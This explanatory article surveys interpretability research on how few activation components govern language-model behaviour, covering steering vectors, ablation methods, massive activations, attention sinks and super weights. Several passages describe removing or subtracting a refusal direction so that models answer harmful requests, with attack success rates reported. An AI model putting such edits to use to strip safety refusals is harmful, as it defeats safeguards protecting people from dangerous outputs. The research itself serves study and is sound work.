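# How sparse are the activation components that control a language model's behaviour?

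## What does it mean to say that few components control a behaviour?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To make each prediction, it computes a very large number of intermediate values, called activations. Interpretability researchers, who study how these networks reach their answers, change some activations while the model runs and observe how the output changes. They often report that a small share of the activations has most of the effect. A common test case is refusal, the tendency of a chat model to turn down harmful requests.

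Estimates of the share of components needed to control a behaviour differ widely. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) switched off refusal in Llama 3.2 3B nearly as well with nine numbers out of 3,072 as with all of them. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) needed about half of the corresponding numbers in four other models. Both results can be right because the two groups edited different models in different ways, ranked the numbers by different rules and stopped discarding them at different points.

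### The parts one can count

These chat models are transformers, networks built as a stack of similar layers. For each token, the model carries a list of numbers, called the residual stream, from the first layer to the last. Each entry in the list is called a coordinate, though papers also use "dimension" or "channel". Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens through several parallel attention heads, each of which computes its own weights over those tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block handles one token at a time. It expands the residual stream into a longer list of hidden numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and shrinks the result back to the stream's width with a matrix called the down projection. The hidden numbers that enter the down projection are called neurons.

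Write x(l) for a token's residual stream as it enters layer l. The update is then

x(l+1) = x(l) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) is the attention output, which depends on this token and all earlier ones, and m(l) is the MLP output, which depends on x(l) + a(l). Each block only adds to the stream. An experimenter can therefore edit what one block writes and let everything else through untouched, and that is how Siu and colleagues work. A component, in their usage, is one whole attention or MLP block.

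Underneath lie the weights, the numbers that training fixes and that turn one list of activations into the next. Activations change with every input, while weights stay put. For Llama 3.2 3B, the architecture figures in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) give these totals:

| Part | Number | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream coordinates | 3,072 | per token, at every layer |
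| Components | 56 | 28 layers × 2 blocks |
| Attention heads | 672 | 28 layers × 24 heads |
| Neurons | 229,376 | 28 layers × 8,192 hidden units |
| Weights | 3.21 billion | whole model |

A percentage means little unless we know which row of the table it refers to. Nine coordinates are 0.3% of 3,072, while the same share of the neurons would be about 670, and of the weights more than nine million. Papers also differ in how they count the same kind of component. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) counts neurons as the table does, by multiplying the number of layers by the MLP width. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts one neuron at two token positions as two units, so its total grows with the length of the prompt.

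One can also count the connections between a model's parts. In the same Llama model, Cheng and colleagues needed about 13,500 of 124,441 connections (11%) to reproduce 85% of the effect of their full 3,072-coordinate edit. So refusal steering in one network can involve just nine coordinates at the point of the edit and thousands of connections after it.

### Adding a direction and removing it

A steering vector is a list of numbers, as long as the residual stream, that an experimenter adds to the stream or takes out of it. The commonest way to build one is the difference in means. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of their models, averaged the residual stream over each set at a given layer and token position, and subtracted:

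r = (mean of x over harmful prompts) − (mean of x over harmless prompts)

A coordinate that has the same average on both sets comes out at zero. A coordinate that separates them comes out large.

The simplest use of such a vector is addition. With h for the stream at one layer, s for the steering vector and α for a chosen strength, the edit is

h ← h + αs

If s is a refusal vector, a positive α makes the model refuse even harmless requests, and a negative α makes it comply with harmful ones.

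Directional ablation works differently. It removes however much of the direction is already there, which is the activation's projection onto r:

v′ = v − (v·r / ‖r‖²) r

Here v is the activation, v·r is the dot product (multiply matching coordinates and add up the results), and ‖r‖² is the squared length of r. An example with four coordinates shows how ablation differs from addition. Let r = (3, 1, 1, 1), with squared length 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12, and let v = (4, 2, 5, 5). The dot product is 12 + 2 + 5 + 5 = 24, so the component of v along r is 2r. Ablation subtracts 2r and leaves (−2, 0, 3, 3), whose dot product with r is zero. Addition with α = −1 subtracts r only once and leaves (1, 1, 4, 4), whose dot product with r is still 12. Addition makes the same change at every token, while the amount ablation subtracts depends on each token's activation, so a few coordinates that are enough for one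 edit may not be enough for the other.

The edits also differ in where they apply. Arditi and colleagues add their vector at a single layer but ablate the direction at every layer and every token position.

A direction is "one thing" only in a geometric sense, so a behaviour that depends on a single direction may still involve every coordinate. Removing (3, 1, 1, 1) altered all four coordinates of v, and removing a typical direction from Llama 3.2 3B would alter all 3,072.

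### Active, sufficient, necessary

"A few units control the behaviour" can mean that only a few are strongly active when the behaviour occurs, that a few are enough to produce it, or that it fails without them. The first claim rests only on observation, and a neuron may respond to every harmful prompt even if nothing later in the network depends on it. The other two claims each require a different intervention to test.

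Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish sufficient from necessary activations by copying activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and a second run starts from "The Louvre is in". If copying some activations from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run makes the model answer "Rome", those activations were sufficient to restore the answer. Activations in the Colosseum run were necessary to maintain the answer if the model no longer says "Rome" when they are replaced with those from the Louvre run.

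The two tests, restoring a part and breaking it, can pick out different parts of the same mechanism. If a later part C works only when A and B are both intact, restoring A alone does not make C work, but breaking A alone stops it. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A alone is enough, and breaking A alone has no effect because B is still intact. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" attention heads that contribute little until an experimenter disables the main ones, and cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. In a network with backups, a necessity test, which breaks parts, understates how much each part matters.

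A set of components can be sufficient for a behaviour without being the smallest such set. Heimersheim and Nanda note that studies of circuits (parts of a model's computation that can reproduce a behaviour) usually don't claim to have found the smallest one, and Siu and colleagues say the same of their sets of components. A reported fraction is therefore best read as an upper bound on what the behaviour needs, because a better search might find a smaller set.

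Whether an experiment shows sufficiency or necessity also depends on which behaviour is being explained. If removing the refusal direction from a few components makes the model start answering harmful requests, the edit is sufficient for compliance. The same result is evidence that those components are necessary for refusal, but it doesn't show that they could produce a refusal by themselves.

Arditi and colleagues call their direction both necessary and sufficient, because ablating it stops refusals and adding it causes them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply a stricter standard to such terms in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that an intervention establishes an average effect over the prompts tested, whereas strict necessity concerns what would have happened on a particular input. Uniqueness, meaning that no other set of parts would produce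 the behaviour, is a further claim. They annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports, which they attribute more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable results. The average effect is enough for comparing fractions of components, as long as readers don't take "these units suffice" to mean "only these units suffice".

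### How to remove something, and what to compare it with

To test whether a model depends on a unit, an experimenter replaces the unit's activation with another value. Zero ablation sets it to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. The two methods can give different results. Suppose a unit's activation is about 40 on every input. Zero ablation removes a constant that the rest of the network relies on, so the unit seems essential. Mean ablation barely changes the activation, so the unit seems irrelevant. Both results are correct, because zero ablation tests whether the network needs the value at all, while mean ablation tests whether it needs the variation in that value.

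Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. Arora and colleagues also warn that zeros can push a network into states it never normally enters. But *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared the two methods on models that score chatbot answers, found that mean ablation gave more variable results, and chose zero ablation.

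Even the exact location of an edit can change which units rank as important. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) ablated the heads of GPT-2 small with two pieces of code that acted at different points inside the attention block. The heads' scores were almost uncorrelated between the two (r = 0.057), and the two top-five lists had no head in common. One of the two versions was a mistake that came from existing code. The choice of score also matters. GPT-2 small got 0% of the arithmetic problems right before any ablation, so accuracy could not have revealed damage, but the probability the model gave to the right answer still could.

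Circuit studies usually express sufficiency as faithfulness. Let m be some measure of the behaviour, such as how strongly the model favours the right next token over a wrong one. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. If the full model scores 5, the fully ablated one 1 and the circuit 4.4, faithfulness is 3.4/4, or 0.85. That happens to be the pass mark Cheng and colleagues use. A laxer pass mark would give a smaller circuit.

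Units can score highly without being special, so a researcher can also test the complement, meaning everything left out of the circuit. This involves ablating the circuit, keeping the rest and computing the same ratio, which should fall to about zero if the circuit holds what the behaviour needs. Siu and colleagues ran a steering version of this test by editing only the components they had excluded. The attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model answers, was 1.6% in Gemma 2 2B and 34.6% in Qwen3-4B, so the excluded components in Qwen3-4B carried a good deal of the refusal signal.

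The other control is a random subset of the same size. If random units do as well as the chosen ones, the result reflects how redundant the model is rather than where the behaviour is located. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns this into a formal test, which a circuit passes if it is more faithful than a set proportion of random circuits. A companion test checks whether knocking out the circuit does more damage than knocking out a random one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), all 75 circuits beat each of the 100 random sets of connections drawn to match them. But *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) found about the same average benchmark accuracy after targeted removals as after random ones of equal size.

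Random subsets also provide a baseline score, which may not be zero. On two multiple-choice benchmarks in *Query Circuits* (2025), random circuits and complements both scored around 0.1 to 0.2, so a circuit that scored 0.2 there would be no better than a random one.

### One direction, two sets of coordinates

All these tests take the units as given. That is reasonable for neurons and heads, but less obviously so for residual-stream coordinates, because a direction does not depend on the axes used to describe it.

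In the earlier example, r = (3, 1, 1, 1), the first coordinate supplies 9 of the 12 units of squared length, or 75%. If we rotate the axes so that the same arrow reads (√3, √3, √3, √3), the squared length is still 12, but each coordinate supplies 3, or 25%. If we also rewrite the activations in the new axes, every dot product is unchanged and directional ablation removes exactly what it removed before. The direction is the same, but it is sparse only in the original axes. Only experiments can settle whether a trained transformer's own axes have some special standing, which researchers call a privileged basis.

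The stopping rule can affect the count as much as the choice of axes does. Covering 75% of the squared length takes one coordinate out of four in the original axes and three out of four in the rotated ones. Covering 95% takes all four in either, since the three largest coordinates of (3, 1, 1, 1) cover only 11/12, about 92%. Siu and colleagues got their figure of roughly half of all coordinates by requiring 95% of the squared length. Cheng and colleagues used no such threshold. They discarded more and more coordinates, according to an estimate of each one's influence on the output, and measured how many harmful requests the model still answered.

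## What are massive activations, and what happens when they are removed?

Ranking coordinates by size is an obvious way to look for important ones. In most language models, this turns up a few numbers thousands of times larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these numbers in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They fed short sentences to LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, and recorded the hidden state, which is the residual streams of all the tokens together, at the output of a middle layer. Each hidden state held about 40,000 activations, with a median size of about 0.2. At most four were far larger, and the largest, at about 2,000, was roughly 10,000 times the median.

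"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" defines an activation as massive if its size is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median size in its hidden state. In one hidden state of LLaMA2-7B, the four largest activations were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The fifth was 157 and the tenth was 46.

Massive activations also occur in fixed coordinates and at particular kinds of token. In LLaMA2-7B they occur only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and at the first period or line break. A text with neither a period nor a line break has two massive activations instead of four. LLaMA2-13B has them in coordinates 2100 and 4743, at the first token alone. In Mixtral-8x7B they also appear at other punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of".

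The share of activations that are massive depends on the length of the text. Four out of 40,000 is 0.01%, but a text of 4,096 tokens gives a hidden state of nearly 17 million activations, still with four massive ones, so the share falls to about 0.00002%. It is more informative to say that massive activations occur in two of the 4,096 coordinates, at one or two tokens. That count of coordinates holds only in the model's own axes, because rotating the axes would spread the same outliers over many coordinates.

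In LLaMA2-7B, the large values appear abruptly after layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. A separate group, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), traced these values through several Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. One or two early blocks add the large values to the residual stream. The blocks after them add amounts a hundred to a thousand times smaller, so the large values persist until a block near the end cancels them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. The early jump comes from a few unusual weights and, according to Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, from a single coordinate of the early MLP block's input.

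### Outlier features are something else

In 2022, Tim Dettmers and colleagues described "outlier features", which are easy to confuse with massive activations. An outlier feature is a whole coordinate that is large at many tokens, while a massive activation is one number at one token. Sun and colleagues applied a version of that definition, counting a coordinate as an outlier feature if its activations exceeded 6.0 at more than 25% of layers and 6% of tokens, in more than 90 of 100 texts. They found 10 such coordinates in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which had massive activations. Two papers that each report a few "outlier dimensions" in the same model may therefore be listing different coordinates.

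### Setting them to zero, and setting them to their mean

To test whether a model depends on massive activations, Sun and colleagues overwrote only those activations at layer 2 of LLaMA2-7B and layer 4 of LLaMA2-13B, then let the rest of the computation continue. They measured perplexity on three collections of text. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones. They also averaged each model's accuracy over five sets of questions, asked without worked examples ("zero-shot"). The perplexities below are for WikiText, one of the three collections.

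| Edit to the massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing up to four activations stopped LLaMA2-7B from working as a language model. Its accuracy across five question sets fell to 36.75%, which is no better than guessing. Guessing would score about 40%, because three of the sets offer two answers per question and the other two mostly offer four. As a control, zeroing the same number of activations of about median size caused no loss in performance. This control matches the number of activations but not the size of the change. Zeroing a median activation moves the residual stream by about 0.2, while zeroing the largest massive activation moves it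 by more than 2,000. The control therefore rules out the possibility that zeroing any few activations would break the model, but it doesn't show what an equally large change elsewhere would do.

For the last row of the table, the researchers replaced each massive activation with its average over 100 texts, using the same value for every input. The model predicted just as well with these fixed values, so its predictions depend on the values being present but not on how they vary from text to text.

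A bias term behaves the same way. In the linear layer y = Wx + b, the vector b is the same for every x, so it carries no information about x, yet deleting it shifts every output. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations work as biases stored in the residual stream. Measurements of the unedited model are consistent with this. The largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 across texts, with a standard deviation of 141, or about 6% of the average, while a typical activation's standard deviation was larger than its average.

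The experiment fixed the values of the massive activations but left them at their usual tokens. Their positions still depend partly on the text, because the first period can come early or late. So the result shows that the size of a massive activation carries no information the model needs, but leaves open whether its location does.

### How a large number attracts attention

The damage from zeroing comes largely through the attention blocks. In each attention head, every token produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To decide how much a token should draw from an earlier one, the head takes the dot product of the later token's query with the earlier token's key, which gives a score. A function called softmax turns the scores s into weights that add up to 1:

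weight of token i = exp(s_i) / (sum of exp(s_j) over all visible tokens j)

The head's output is the average of the values under these weights.

Before all this, a normalisation step rescales each token's residual stream. In the Llama models, it divides every coordinate by the root mean square of all the coordinates, then multiplies by a learned factor. Suppose a token has two coordinates of size 2,500 and 1,500, and its other 4,094 are 0.2. The root mean square is about 46. Ignoring the learned factors, the two large coordinates become 55 and 33, and the others shrink to about 0.004. At an ordinary token whose coordinates are all 0.2, each would become 1. The massive activations therefore make the other coordinates more than 200 times smaller than they would otherwise be, so almost nothing remains of what distinguished that token from others.

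Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared the vectors of tokens with massive activations before and after the early block that creates those activations. The vectors differed before the block but pointed in almost the same direction after it. The keys of these tokens are therefore almost constant, and in many heads other tokens' queries match these keys better than ordinary ones. Sun and colleagues found slightly positive attention scores for the tokens with massive activations and mostly negative scores for the rest. Softmax magnifies such gaps. If one token scores 1 and a hundred others score −4, the one token gets about 60% of the weight.

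Researchers call a token that draws this much attention without carrying much meaning an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), cites a finding that in Llama and other widely used models the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads. It hardly matters which token comes first. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each token in a model's vocabulary in first position, more than 98% of these tokens developed massive activations in all seven models tested. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention blocks apply the same fixed linear map to it in every prompt. The same is nearly true of periods and line breaks because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

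The values of the sink tokens are also nearly constant. Sun and colleagues split each head's output into the part that came from the sink tokens and the part from all the others. Within a layer, the sink part was almost identical for every later token and very similar across prompts. The attention block in effect adds a constant vector to each token, which explains how two coordinates at one or two tokens can affect the whole text.

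If a model builds massive activations to get this constant, it shouldn't need them when the constant is supplied directly. Sun and colleagues tested this by training versions of GPT-2, a small, older OpenAI model, from scratch. In one version, every head had an extra learned key k′ and value v′ that belonged to no token in the text, so it could put its spare attention on k′ and receive v′. This version predicted text as well as the standard one, put most of its attention on k′, and had no massive activations.

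In GPT-2, at least, preventing massive activations required both a key to absorb attention and a learned constant in the head's output. Massive activations still formed with k′ and v′ both fixed at zero, which let a head discard attention but added no constant to its output. They also formed when the researchers added a learned constant without the key.

### What a wider range of models showed

The founding study had tested zeroing on two closely related models and the added key and value on one small one. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the zero-and-mean experiment on many more. They also placed a start marker before each text, as most models expect, where the earlier study had usually left it out. These are some of their perplexities on WikiText:

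| Model | Unedited | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon2 11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Constants can replace massive activations in every model listed (right-hand column), as the original study found. But zeroing them hardly harms Phi-4 and Falcon2 11B (middle column), even though their massive activations meet the same definition as Llama 2's, so the results don't support the claim that massive activations are indispensable. Size doesn't explain the difference, and Owen and colleagues found no clear way to tell the two kinds of model apart. They did notice a weak tendency for zeroing to do the most harm where the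 values rise steeply in the first layers, stay flat, and fall steeply at the end. Gemma 7B is an exception, because zeroing ruins its performance even though its values peak in the last layer.

Other parts of the original description also turned out to be less general:

- Three Gemma models, from Google, had massive activations only when the text began with the start marker.
- In Falcon 7B and two Gemma 3 models, massive activations also occurred at words with plenty of meaning, such as "polished" and "cold".
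- In several Gemma models the values kept growing from layer to layer.
- OLMo 2 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, had none at all, though zeroing them in the earlier OLMo 7B sent its perplexity above 15,000.

What did hold across models is that massive activations are few and keep to very few fixed coordinates.

The added key and value were the least successful remedy. Owen and colleagues confirmed that these additions shrink the largest activations in GPT-2, but the modified model scored lower on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model that they trained, the method did not reduce the largest activation, which was 1,416 without the additions and 1,512 with them. Attention went to the added key for a few layers and then moved back to the start marker. Combining the method with a rule that rescales the weights during training reduced the maximum to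 158 and raised average accuracy on a set of tests from 50.3% to 52.0%. Attention remained concentrated on a few tokens under every remedy they tried.

### Massive activations and sinks can come apart

That last observation suggests that massive activations are not the only way to make a sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model several times on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the recipe each time. The sink ratio in the table is roughly the share of attention heads that concentrate on the first token.

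| Training recipe | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalisation replaced by a bounded function | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| No training on predictions early in a text | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

With the bounded function, large activations mostly disappear and sinks become more common. In the last row, sinks become much rarer while the largest activation grows tenfold. Perplexity barely changes in any run, so neither feature is necessary for a good language model, although removing one from a trained model that relies on it may make the model collapse. The same distinction applies to every ablation result, because zeroing a component shows what this particular network depends on, and a network trained without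 that component could do the same job differently.

A common explanation for sinks is that softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head that has found nothing relevant still has to put its attention somewhere. A token with almost no content is a harmless place for it. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves a version of this for tasks in which a model should act only when it meets a particular trigger. Any softmax model that does such a task well must have a strong sink at positions without the trigger. When the experimenters replaced softmax with a function whose weights need not add up to 1, a small model solved the task about as well and put almost no attention on the first token.

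Attention sinks form differently in different model designs. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the first-token sink in GPT-2-style models to three interacting parts, including a learned bias in the queries, and concludes that no single mechanism causes all sinks.

A gate gives each head another way to do nothing. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied the output of each head by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token:

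gated output = output × σ(xW)

Here x is the token's normalised residual stream, W is a learned matrix, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. A gate near zero almost removes the head's output. In a 15-billion-parameter model, this gating cut the average attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the largest activation, averaged over layers, from 1,053 to 94. Perplexity improved slightly, from 6.03 to 5.76. Gating the values instead cut the largest activation to 125 but left 29.7% of attention on the first token, another case of a sink without massive activations.

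Massive activations nearly vanish when a model has a gate, even though a gate supplies no constant vector. This complicates the view that they are stored biases. GPT-2 with a zero key and value could also discard attention, but it still developed massive activations. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) offers a possible explanation based on training. When many later tokens attend to one early token, the training corrections from all of them pass back through that token, and earlier work suggests that this pressure helps create massive activations. A gate weakens each of those corrections. The evidence comes from two fairly small models, so it's too early to say that this explains the difference between the gate and the zero key and value.

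### Which current models have them

Most open models still have massive activations. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 5,000 texts through 24 models from eight families and found that 20 met the 2024 definition. The largest value in their comparison, almost 700,000, was in Gemma 3 27B. Such large values make it harder to save memory by storing activations with few bits, because a scale that has to reach 700,000 leaves little precision for ordinary values.

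Three of the four models that failed the definition are from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family. The family's fourth model passed with a peak of only 167, whereas Qwen3 32B, from the previous generation, peaked above 35,000. According to Su and colleagues, Qwen3.5 uses gated attention, so low values would be expected from the gating experiments, although Chen and colleagues make no claim about the cause. The other model that failed, Qwen2.5 1.5B, has activations of nearly 8,000, but the median at its peak token is also high, at about 14, so the ratio is 574, below the required 1,000.

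OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b has a different remedy. Each head has an extra learned number in the denominator of the softmax, which acts as a phantom position and lets the weights on real tokens add up to less than 1. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) measured that 34% to 48% of the model's attention goes to this position. Yet Chen and colleagues recorded an activation of 43,008 in the same model. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests that the model may still need massive activations at the first token to supply a constant, because the phantom position has no value vector and can't supply one. The GPT-2 version with a zero key and value couldn't supply a constant either, and it also still had massive activations.

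Less is known about the newest designs. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 combines gated attention with layers that don't use softmax. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) notes that Kimi K3's developers published test scores but no measurements of sinks or activation sizes. The paper's own gated models, with about a million parameters each, didn't reproduce the benefit that gating has in larger models. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) found sink-like states in Qwen3.6 that come and go from layer to layer. All of this evidence concerns models with public weights, because measuring activations requires access to the model's internals.

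### Needed for every behaviour, specific to none

Suppose a researcher looks for the activations behind refusal in the chat version of LLaMA2-7B, which has massive activations of about the same size and in the same places as the base model. Zeroing four of them would stop the model from refusing, because it could no longer write a sensible sentence. Zeroing four random activations would have no such effect, so the result would pass the usual comparison with a random subset. The four would count as necessary for refusal, but they would be equally necessary for arithmetic, translation or anything else the model does. To rule out this kind of general damage, the researcher has to check that unrelated abilities survive the same edit. Mean ablation also helps detect the problem, because it barely changes these activations and so should leave refusal intact.

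Massive activations can also distort steering vectors computed as a difference in means, because averaging over a limited number of prompts doesn't fully cancel what the two sets have in common. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B has a standard deviation of 141. With two sets of 128 prompts, like those of Arditi and colleagues, chance alone would typically produce a difference of 141 × √(2/128), or about 18, in that coordinate, compared with about 0.06 in an ordinary coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.5. A vector computed at a token with massive activations could therefore have nearly all its squared length in one or two coordinates and look extremely sparse, for reasons unrelated to refusal. This problem doesn't arise at tokens without massive activations.

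In the version of Llama 3.2 3B without chat training, zeroing a handful of massive activations raises perplexity from 7 to more than 18,000. When Cheng and colleagues used nine coordinates to switch off refusal in Llama 3.2 3B, the model kept answering, including requests it would otherwise have refused. Both interventions involve very few activation components, but only the second is evidence about refusal.

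## Can a single weight decide whether a model works?

In some models, a single weight can decide this. Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, has about seven billion weights, and setting one of them to zero turns its output into gibberish. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found this weight by tracing massive activations back to where they start. They call it a super weight, meaning one whose removal raises the model's prediction error by orders of magnitude.

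### From an early MLP block to the residual stream

The MLP block in Llama models has three weight matrices. If h is a token's residual stream after normalisation, the block computes

n = SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_up h)

y = W_down n

The gate and up projections each turn h into a list with one entry per neuron. SiLU(z) = z·σ(z) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry (⊙) gives the neurons n. The down projection then turns the neurons into the block's output, y.

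The weight W_down[j, k] sets how strongly neuron k feeds coordinate j:

y_j = sum over k of W_down[j, k] · n_k

This sum usually consists of thousands of small terms. But if neuron k is extremely active and W_down[j, k] is unusually large, their product dominates the sum. The large value then stays in the residual stream as a massive activation.

This gives a quick way to search for super weights. Yu and colleagues run a single prompt and record the largest input and output of every down projection. In Llama-7B, the input spikes at neuron 7003 and the output at coordinate 3968, both in the third layer, so the super weight is W_down[3968, 7003]. They set this weight to zero and repeat the search until the large activations have mostly gone. In LLaMA2-7B, the search leads to a weight that feeds coordinate 2533, one of the two coordinates with massive activations.

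Most of the models that Yu and colleagues examined have no more than three super weights, though Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, has six. Several super weights often feed the same coordinate, as all four in OLMo-7B do. Super weights stay in the same places after chat training. Yu and colleagues list one in the 25th of OLMo-7B's 32 layers, although they describe super weights as always being in an early layer.

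### Removing one weight, or 7,000 others

Yu and colleagues edited Llama-7B in three ways to compare the super weight with other large weights. They measured perplexity on WikiText-2 and average accuracy on seven sets of questions.

| Edit to Llama-7B | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67 | 70.11% |
| Super weight set to zero | 1,211 | 35.14% |
| 7,000 largest other weights set to zero | 6.08 | 69.22% |
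| Super weight set to zero, massive activation restored | 721 | 50.09% |

Some of the 7,000 other weights are larger than the super weight, so size alone doesn't explain its importance.

The last row shows a test of whether the super weight matters only because it produces the massive activation. Removing the weight shrank that activation by 75%, and restoring the activation alone recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. That figure may be too high, because two of the seven scores in the row match the unedited model's to the second decimal while the other five are far lower, which looks like a copying error. The recovery on those five alone is about 31%. Either way, most of the accuracy is still lost, probably because the weight also contributes to coordinate 3968 at every other token.

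Removing the super weight shifts the model's predictions towards common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigns a probability of 81.4% to "cold". Without the super weight, its top prediction is "the", at 9.0%.

### The weights that lead into a neuron

In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) studied the weights that lead into neurons, whereas a super weight leads out of one. In the layer where massive activations begin, they picked the five neurons with the largest values at the start marker. They call these neurons' rows in the gate and up projections "massive weights". In Llama 3 8B, this is 2 × 5 × 4,096 = 40,960 weights, or 0.0005% of the model.

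Zeroing these rows sets the five neurons to zero on every input. In Llama 3 8B, this raised WikiText perplexity from 5.75 to 105 and cut average accuracy from 73.0% to 39.4%. The same edit to Llama 3.1 405B, a model about fifty times larger, raised perplexity from 1.41 to 1,786.

Much the same mechanism can therefore count as one weight, five neurons or 40,960 weights, depending on which part of it an experimenter removes. None of these counts is wrong, but comparing them as percentages would suggest differences in sparsity that don't exist.

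Oh and colleagues also tried the opposite edit, keeping the five neurons' rows and zeroing all the others in the same two matrices. Llama 3 8B still scored 71.0%. They conclude that training concentrates on the massive weights. But the experiment covers only one layer, so the result also fits a more modest reading, that producing massive activations is the main thing this block does that the other layers can't make up for.

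### One input coordinate that opens the gate

In Llama 3.2 1B, Mao and colleagues traced those neurons' high activity at the first token to the input of the second layer's MLP block. They fed the model random sequences of five tokens. In one typical sequence, coordinate 894 of the MLP input was 8.8 at the first token, while every other coordinate there was below 2 in absolute value. At the other four tokens, coordinate 894 was between about −0.8 and 1.0.

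Mao and colleagues then replaced the block's input with random numbers. The block produced massive activations when they swapped the largest number into coordinate 894, but not when they swapped it into coordinate 0 or 1742. They call coordinate 894 the model's "massive activation gating channel".

The formula for the MLP block explains why one moderately large input can have such an effect. Suppose input coordinate i has the value x, and the others stay fixed. As x grows, the entries of W_gate h and W_up h both grow in proportion to x. SiLU shuts off the neurons whose gate weight for coordinate i is negative. Each of the others multiplies two numbers proportional to x, so the output grows with the square of x:

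y ≈ x² · (sum over j of W_gate[j, i] · W_up[j, i] · w_j)

The sum runs over the neurons j whose gate weight for coordinate i is positive, and w_j is column j of the down projection. Raising x from 1 to 8.8 makes this term about 77 times larger.

Neuron 1417 alone accounts for almost the whole sum for coordinate 894. The output is therefore close to a multiple of one column of the down projection, and that column has its largest entries in the coordinates where massive activations appear. In LLaMA2-7B, two neurons dominate. One of them is neuron 7890, which the super weight connects to coordinate 2533, so research on super weights and research on massive activations have both identified this neuron.

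Mao and colleagues found a gating channel in each of the six models they examined, which have 1 billion to 32 billion weights. The channel's position differs from model to model, and in three of the models the trigger is a large negative value.

In an earlier explanation by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the output also grows with the square of a quantity, but that quantity is the input's projection onto a direction that may involve many coordinates. The explanation assumes that SiLU barely changes its input at the relevant tokens. Mao and colleagues found this roughly true in LLaMA2-7B, the model for which Sun, Canziani and colleagues worked out the details, but not in the other five models. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the cosine similarity between SiLU's input and output was only 0.23, where 1 would mean the same direction.

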